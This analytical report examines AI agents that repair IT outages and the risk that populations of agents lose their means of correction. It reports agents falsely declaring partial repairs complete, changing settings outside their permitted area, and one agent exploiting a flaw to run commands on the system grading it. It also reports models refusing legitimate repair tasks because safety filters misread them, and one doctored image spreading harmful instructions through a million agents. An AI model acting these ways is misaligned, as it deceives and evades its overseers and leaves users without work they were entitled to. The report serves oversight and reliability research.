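AWS introduced a more general safeguard, Greenlight, in December 2026. Customers write rules for their agents, and AWS uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will stay within them. It would be valuable to prove, for example, that no agent can touch the backups. But the proof covers only the rules that customers thought to write, and it can't show that a permitted repair is the right one. Customers would also need to know whether agents can still act if Greenlight is down. Facebook faced the same choice with its audit tool, which let commands through when it malfunctioned.

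### Repairs that agents wrongly report as complete

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often agents succeed when they are allowed to make changes. The test has 20 repair tasks in running copies of three business applications, and each agent had an hour per task. To pass, the agent had to restore the service while traffic continued, without changing anything outside the permitted area. The repair also had to last, for example through a restart.

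The best configuration, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time. Scores are rising quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 36%, while its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 54%. Each task ran only three times at each setting, so small differences between models mean little.

Agents made their first correct change in a median of 3.3 minutes. They were much worse at judging whether they had finished. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 attempts. They declared 549 of these (92%) complete, but only 15 passed.

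Even when agents made every necessary change, 41% of their attempts failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped while the service was still impaired, often by a backlog or damaged records. Most of the others failed a safety check. In 38 cases, the agent corrected a limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

A false report of success can prolong an outage, because engineers may stop looking for the fault or let users return too early. It can also hide problems that may appear later. In 782 failed attempts, the repair was in place when the agent finished but failed after a restart or when something triggered the fault again. In 448, the agent had changed a setting it was not supposed to touch, usually in a different part of the system from the fault.

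Giving agents more time to reason didn't help much. For the eight models with five effort settings, the average cost more than doubled from the lowest setting to the highest, while the pass rate rose from 39.2% to 43.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The test also showed that agents depend on their model providers. Some models refused to work because safety filters misclassified the task as a cyberattack, though retrying usually worked. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 got too little capacity from its provider, and more than a third of its failures came from running out of time or steps.

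Fu and colleagues otherwise kept the agents' tools working, so the agents could always reach their model's provider and read the monitoring data. The 64.3% success rate therefore applies to outages that leave the recovery path intact. The rate would presumably be lower for lockouts.

Agents have scored lower in some other tests. *SRE-Marathon* (September 2026) gave them a continuous stream of overlapping faults and misleading alerts, and the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often located the faults but rarely repaired them in time as the load increased. Fu and colleagues also cite DBA-Bench, a 2026 database test in which human administrators made safe repairs in 93.4% of cases and the best automated method in 17.9%.

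### How two agents can make the same mistake

An agent can misread monitoring data and still give an explanation that sounds convincing. In Cloud-OpsBench, a test cited by Fu and colleagues, agents named the right cause 76% of the time but often without adequate evidence. In ORCA-bench, another test they cite, the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. People also misread data, as Cloudflare's engineers did in November 2025 when they suspected an attack. But engineers who can't open their own dashboards have little chance of catching an agent's mistake.

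Records of past incidents can mislead an agent too. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, Azure SRE Agent finds a program running out of memory and recommends a restart because that solved a similar problem before. This is reasonable for one program, but ordinary restarts failed during Microsoft's November 2026 outage.

Adding a second agent doesn't necessarily add an independent check. AWS describes an arrangement in which one agent diagnoses the fault and another writes the repair for a developer to review. The second agent works from the first one's conclusions, so a wrong diagnosis can lead to a well-written repair for the wrong fault. AWS also offers Ops Agent for both checking software changes before release and investigating outages afterward. If a blind spot led it to approve a harmful change, the same blind spot could keep it from recognizing that change as the cause of an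 outage.

Suppose an agent's diagnosis is wrong 24% of the time, and an independent checker misses 24% of the wrong diagnoses. About 6% of all diagnoses would then be undetected errors (0.24 × 0.24). Now suppose the checker uses the same model as the agent, so it repeats half of the agent's mistakes and misses 24% of the rest. It would miss 62% of the wrong diagnoses, raising undetected errors to about 15% of all diagnoses.

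It is unknown how much the blind spots of two such agents overlap. Shared blind spots could also affect benchmarks. *SREGym* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge diagnoses, including those from agents running on the same model. If the judge shared those agents' blind spots, their scores would be too high.

Checking the service itself is safer. Fu and colleagues measured whether users' requests were succeeding, which required no AI model. They also gave agents read-only access to monitoring data, so an agent could not alter the data to make a failed repair look successful. This was a sensible precaution because an agent in an earlier version of the test had exploited a flaw to run commands on the system that graded it.

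An agent's mistakes can also get into the instructions that people use when the agent is down. Google's agents revise runbooks after incidents and write new ones. If an agent misunderstood an incident, engineers could later repeat its mistake by hand. Meta's Belljar avoids much of this risk by writing a new runbook only after the recovery commands have passed a test.

### How much time agents save

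Most published reports of gains come from the companies that sell the agents. AWS reported that its agent identified the right cause 94% of the time and that early users had shortened repairs by up to 75%, a figure that describes the best results rather than typical ones. In one of AWS's examples, Western Governors University resolved a problem in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours, but nobody repaired the same fault without the agent for comparison.

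Amazon's advertising business published more useful figures because they are averages. According to AWS, nine teams using the agent in April and May 2026 cut investigation time by 58% and total time to resolve an incident by 33%, though Amazon was measuring its own product.

If the other steps took as long as before, investigation originally made up about 57% of the total time (0.33 / 0.58), so even an instant diagnosis would have shortened these incidents by only that much.

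Faster diagnosis would save little time in a lockout like OpenAI's but could save many hours in an outage like Rogers's, where diagnosis took about 14 hours. Google Cloud says that Gemini Cloud Assist can investigate several explanations in parallel. Such a tool might have led Rogers's engineers to the misconfigured distribution routers sooner, but it would still have needed the failed routers' logs, which were unavailable at first.

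Agents can help with coordination even when they can't reach the failed machines. Google's agents follow the chats, calls and documents that staff use during an incident, summarize them and prepare notes for engineers who take over. This could have helped at Microsoft in November 2026, when engineers worked across 11 chats.

AWS's agent also keeps an up-to-date map of a customer's applications and the resources they use. Engineers could use this map to look for dependency loops before an outage, a search that takes a long time by hand. But Meta's experience with Belljar suggests that the map can't replace tests of the recovery path.

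Agents save time, but engineers may lose skills. Stevens reported that the teams running these systems had stayed the same size or shrunk while the systems grew. If agents handle most incidents, the remaining engineers will get less practice at diagnosis.

Suppose an agent cuts diagnosis from 60 minutes to 25, but engineers who rely on it take 90 minutes when it is unavailable. It saves 35 minutes when it works and adds 30 when it doesn't, so it saves time on average unless it is unavailable in more than 54% of outages. Most companies should save time overall, but the delays would occur in the outages that disable the agent, which may be the largest ones. To limit these delays, a company can have engineers diagnose some routine incidents without the agent and exclude it from some drills, as Google does with its experts.

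## Could a population of AI agents lose its means of correction?

A company whose repair agent fails can still ask its engineers to do the job. This becomes harder if AI agents also do most of the company's ordinary work, supervise one another and deal with other companies' agents. A fault in something they all rely on could then stop the work and its repair together. None of the outages at Facebook, OpenAI or the telephone companies was of this kind, so the concern rests on an argument and on experiments with small groups of agents. The argument has five premises:

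1. To correct a fault among agents, somebody has to detect it, diagnose it, exchange messages about it, have the authority to act, make the change, and know a good state to return to.
2. In a large population of agents, other agents and shared services will do or supply most of this.
3. A few model providers, cloud companies, identity services and communication protocols stand behind those agents and services.
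4. A fault in one of these can disable or mislead many agents at once, including the ones that make corrections.
5. People have no other way to make the correction in time.

If all five are true, one fault could both stop the agents' work and remove the means of correcting the fault. "In time" could mean "within hours" or "ever", and the evidence is much stronger for a long outage than for a permanent loss.

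Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, although engineers can sometimes skip a step, as Optus did when it restored its network before looking for the root cause. Authority matters more here than in most earlier outages, because the agents may belong to many different owners.

### Who would make the corrections

Premise 2, that agents and shared services will do most of the correcting, is largely a forecast. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expected large populations of agents to trade, negotiate and help run infrastructure, but noted that such systems were still rare in early 2025. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also wrote about a future network, one of many specialized agents that together can do what none could do alone.

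Tomašev and colleagues want automated systems to watch this network, because agents may interact too often for people to follow. Some of these systems would have permission to stop agents, and AI judges would decide whether an agent had fulfilled a contract. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a trusted program could replace the person who reviews an agent's actions, and that agents could report incidents involving other agents.

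These proposals are reasonable, since nobody can review thousands of actions per second. But they would also help make premise 2 true, because each one gives agents or shared services a larger role in correction.

### How few suppliers there are

Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many agents, because only well-funded companies can afford to train the best ones. They give no market shares, and they acknowledge that newer developers had recently built competitive models more cheaply. Many models are available, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that different brands are weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build their models from the same base.

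Market shares would help estimate how often an agent and its checker use the same provider. Suppose four providers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market, and companies choose agents and checkers without regard to provider. An agent and its checker will then share a provider 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). With ten equal providers, they would share one only 10% of the time. A company can avoid a match by deliberately choosing a different provider for the checker.

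Communication protocols may be harder to diversify, because two agents can talk only if they use the same one. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes two, Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol, as part of the basis for a new economy of agents. Many separate machines run a protocol, so it can't go down all at once the way a data center can, but a flaw in its design affects everyone who uses it.

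Chan and colleagues point out that such flaws can be hard to remove. BGP, for example, has no built-in way to check whether a route announcement is true. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a version with checks, partly because it brings little benefit until many others adopt it too.

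Safety measures can add shared dependencies. Tomašev and colleagues propose registering every agent's identity in a central directory so that people could trace the agent's actions to an owner. They recognize that central infrastructure would be a critical weak point, but they worry that powerful people or agents might capture it. An ordinary outage of the directory could also stop agents from proving who they are.

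### Do different models make the same mistakes?

When a provider's service goes down, every agent that depends on it stops, as users of Claude found in August 2026. It is less clear whether agents built on different models would make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models.

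Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models' wrong answers match. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would probably agree more often than chance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a better baseline, which it estimates from how often other models' wrong answers to the same question would match.

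Results also vary between tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some of this correlation reflects bad luck rather than shared misjudgment, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.90 within a cluster of eight models on 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. A company therefore can't assume that two models that failed independently on one kind of task will also do so when they repair its systems.

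Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, studied programming, which is closer to repair work than answering quiz questions is. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each wrote their own version of the same missile-defense program, but used coding agents instead of people, with 23 models and three programming languages. They then ran a million test cases on the 48 programs that passed a first check. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

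Having three programs vote on each answer still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program had caused more than half of all the failures, and two better ones could outvote it. Voting helped less with mistakes that many programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites another experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, in which combining models brought less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

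A larger population doesn't remove shared errors. Suppose N agents estimate the same quantity, each with an error variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their average is then

ρ + (1 − ρ) / N

If 1,000 agents make uncorrelated errors, the variance of their average error is 0.001 times that of a single agent. With a correlation of 0.1 between agents, the ratio is about 0.101, and it stays above 0.1 even with a million agents. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) predicts that correlated risk will persist as a population of agents grows. Its simulated financial markets produced correlated failures, but the effect of population size remains untested.

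Agents that would otherwise make different mistakes can also make the same one if they read the same bad data. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) consider groups of reviewers that vote on risky changes, such as shutting down a database, and ask how few faults could affect enough reviewers to get a bad change approved. If a change needs three approvals from five reviewers, and three of them read the same out-of-date monitoring data, one fault is enough. Adding reviewers doesn't help if three approvals still suffice, but requiring four would, because a second fault would then have to mislead a reviewer who uses other data.

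He and Yu prove their general results mathematically but don't measure how often real reviewers share a source. They also propose a controller that rejects a change unless its approvals rest on enough separate sources. This works well in normal conditions, but during an outage it could block a correct repair because too few sources are still working.

### How faults spread between agents

A fault in one agent can spread to others through messages. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues ran groups of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, with faults such as lost, delayed or corrupted messages. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80% ended in a failed task. Among failures with complete records, 21% gave no immediate sign of trouble. That share was 76% when only part of a message was missing, because the message still looked valid and the next agent accepted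 it.

Agents in a flat layout completed 53% of tasks despite the faults, compared with about 3% for those in a chain or a hierarchy. The flat layout did better mainly because agents could get the evidence they needed by another route. Switching to the flat layout rescued 19% to 27% of failed tasks, while switching to a different model rescued less than 5%. For this kind of fault, a company would therefore gain more by giving agents another route to the evidence than by adding another model. The routes had to be separate, though, because agents could not recover the evidence when the same fault reached all of them.

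An error in a central agent can be particularly damaging. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted errors in star-shaped groups, where one agent manages the others. In groups built with the LangGraph toolkit, an error in the manager made the whole system fail every time. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) describes how to predict such spread from individual agents' responses. The predictions depend on the group's layout, where the error enters, and which agent's output people use.

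Messages can also deteriorate without a technical fault. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then used it to answer factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% each time. A repair instruction that passed through eight agents could lose details in the same way. The danger is probably smaller than this experiment suggests, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and was told to change the style.

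Deliberate attacks can spread much further. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues in which one doctored image passed harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, for instance, it would reach a million within 20 steps.

The researchers planted all these faults, so their results show how far a fault can spread, but not how often one occurs. The results support premise 4 as a possibility, but don't show how likely it is.

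### Tools for stopping and reversing agents

Most proposals for keeping agents correctable put controls outside the agents. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents' traffic, so a website could shut out agents in an emergency and still serve people. They also propose oversight layers, which let a person or program reject an agent's action, and rollbacks, which undo it. Tomašev and colleagues add circuit breakers, which slow or pause agents when their activity passes a danger level, and procedures for resuming safely if the pause was unnecessary.

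Each of these controls could fail along with the agents. If repair agents share a channel with all the others, closing it shuts out the repair agents too. A circuit breaker that relies on live monitoring may not trip when the monitoring is down, and a rollback needs records from before the mistake.

Tomašev and colleagues expect no single measure to be enough, so they combine four layers: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They think this would be robust enough if the layers' failures are "largely uncorrelated". But in their design the monitoring layer uses data that the market layer produces, so a failure in the market layer could leave the monitoring layer without that data.

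If each layer failed 10% of the time and one-tenth of those failures had a cause common to all four, then under the beta-factor model all four would fail together about 100 times as often as independent layers would.

Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of models, introducing updates gradually and watching for agents that behave alike. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents with the same model are less able to catch one another's errors. It adds that making each agent more reliable leaves fewer errors to spread. These recommendations are sensible but mostly untested at scale. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development.

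### How the means of correction could erode

A company could also lose its means of correction gradually, through budget cuts that each seem harmless. Suppose it has three ways to work without its agents: a trained team, an older program and a contract with another supplier. All three cost money and are rarely used. If each has an independent 20% chance of being cut every year, each has about a 33% chance of lasting five years, and there is about a 30% chance that all three will be gone by then.

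To save money, companies may make monitoring weaker and less independent. Chan and colleagues note that more capable AI monitors cost more to run, so a company might choose less capable ones or use them less. It could also cut costs by moving the monitors onto the platform that runs the agents. They would work just as well there, but would stop working if the platform failed. Competition could add to the pressure to cut costs, as Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents with thorough safety checks will be slower and more expensive, and will lose business to agents without them.

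Good recovery tools can weaken other protections. According to Chan and colleagues, users have less reason to watch an agent closely if they know they can reverse its mistakes. People may also ignore warnings that come too often.

As a population of agents grows, its messaging service can become unsafe for repairs even if nobody changes the service, because repair messages may have to compete with more traffic. Suppose the service can handle 12,000 messages per second, and each agent normally sends one every ten seconds. With 1,000 agents, normal traffic is 100 messages per second, and a fault that triples it to 300 leaves the service well within its capacity. With 100,000 agents, the same fault produces 30,000 messages per second, and a repair message that gets no priority has only a 40% chance of getting through.

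The evidence for this kind of erosion comes mainly from ordinary computer systems. At Meta, for example, routine software upgrades made recovery tools depend on obscure services. Agents could plausibly speed it up by taking over work that people would otherwise practice, but this is still conjecture.

### An invented failure on the model of Facebook's

In an invented example, 200 companies use 100,000 agents to order goods and arrange deliveries. Before two agents deal with each other, each shows a credential from a shared identity service. Credentials last only 15 minutes, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. The service issues them from regional offices that check a central record.

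During maintenance, an engineer runs a command to measure the service's spare capacity. A bug in the tool that checks commands lets it through, and it cuts every regional office off from the central record. All the offices then stop issuing credentials at the same time, because an office that has lost contact might approve a banned agent.

| Facebook, 2021 | Invented agent network |
|---|---|
| A maintenance command took down the backbone | A maintenance command cuts off the central record |
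| DNS servers withdrew their routes | Regional offices stop issuing credentials |
| Many diagnostic tools needed DNS | Monitoring and repair agents need credentials |
| Out-of-band access needed DNS too | The emergency console signs people in through the identity service |
| Engineers had to go to the data centers | The identity service's engineers have to go to theirs |

If the agents last renewed their credentials at random times, a third of the credentials have expired five minutes into the outage. If a repair needs five particular agents, the chance that all five still have valid credentials is then 13% ((2/3)^5). After 15 minutes, none of the agents can work. Longer-lasting credentials for repair agents and an emergency console that people can open with a key from a safe could have prevented the lockout.

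The comparison with Facebook is imperfect because Facebook owned its whole network and could decide alone what to do. In the invented network, the identity service, the cloud companies, the model providers and the 200 customers each control only part of the system. This makes a coordinated repair harder, but it also provides some protection, because a few of the companies might have another way to trade and could carry on.

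Facebook could also send engineers to its own machines. A company that rents its agents has to rely on its suppliers' staff to do this. It may have no influence over agents that other people run on their own computers, and Chan and colleagues note that no intermediary can monitor those agents.

The greatest difference is that Facebook's engineers could restore a known earlier state, in which the backbone was connected. Agents, by contrast, may have placed orders, made payments and sent instructions that one company has recorded and another hasn't. If agents place 100,000 orders an hour and the companies restore backups made up to five minutes apart, more than 8,000 orders could appear in one company's records but not another's. Software can reconcile many of these records, but as Chan and colleagues point out, some actions can't be undone.

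### Reasons to doubt the conclusion

Agents may be more varied than the argument assumes. Claude and Gemini made largely unrelated errors in one of the studies, and different companies give their agents different tools, data and permissions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which is mainly about hiring, cautions against judging reliance on one algorithm by a quick analogy with single-crop farming. Uniformity can even help with repair, because a provider can fix a shared defect for every customer with one update.

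Past outages are also evidence against a permanent loss of correction. Facebook recovered in about six hours, CenturyLink in about 44 and Atlassian in 13 days. In each case, people found or built another way to make the repair, so premise 5 was false. This is strong evidence about companies whose staff understood their systems and had other ways to reach them, but weaker evidence about a future company that has let its agents do nearly all the work for years.

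People can also cut an agent's power, network connection or access to its model without understanding the fault. In May 2010, automated trading contributed to a loss of about $1 trillion in American share values within 15 minutes, and a temporary halt in trading helped stop the fall. Hammond and colleagues cite such pauses as a model for regulating agents. Stopping a large network of agents may take longer because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, overseers have to track every task that one agent has passed to another. Still, as long as people control the data centers, they can almost certainly stop the agents that run there.

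However, stopping a system doesn't restore whatever depended on it. In Facebook's 2021 outage, the services had already stopped, and engineers had to restart them. Suppose 10,000 orders arrive each hour, and agents normally handle them all, but the remaining staff can handle only 500. A six-hour stop leaves a backlog of 57,000 orders. If the agents then return and can handle 12,000 orders an hour, they need more than 28 hours to clear it. For deliveries, this would be expensive but tolerable. For medicines or emergency calls, people might keep a faulty system running because they had no safe way to stop it.

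Whether people can safely switch the agents off therefore depends on how much of the work they can do another way. Hammond and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems of agents should fail gradually, and a company can test this by operating without its agents for a few hours before they fail. If it can't, it has a reason to rebuild its fallbacks before giving the agents more work.
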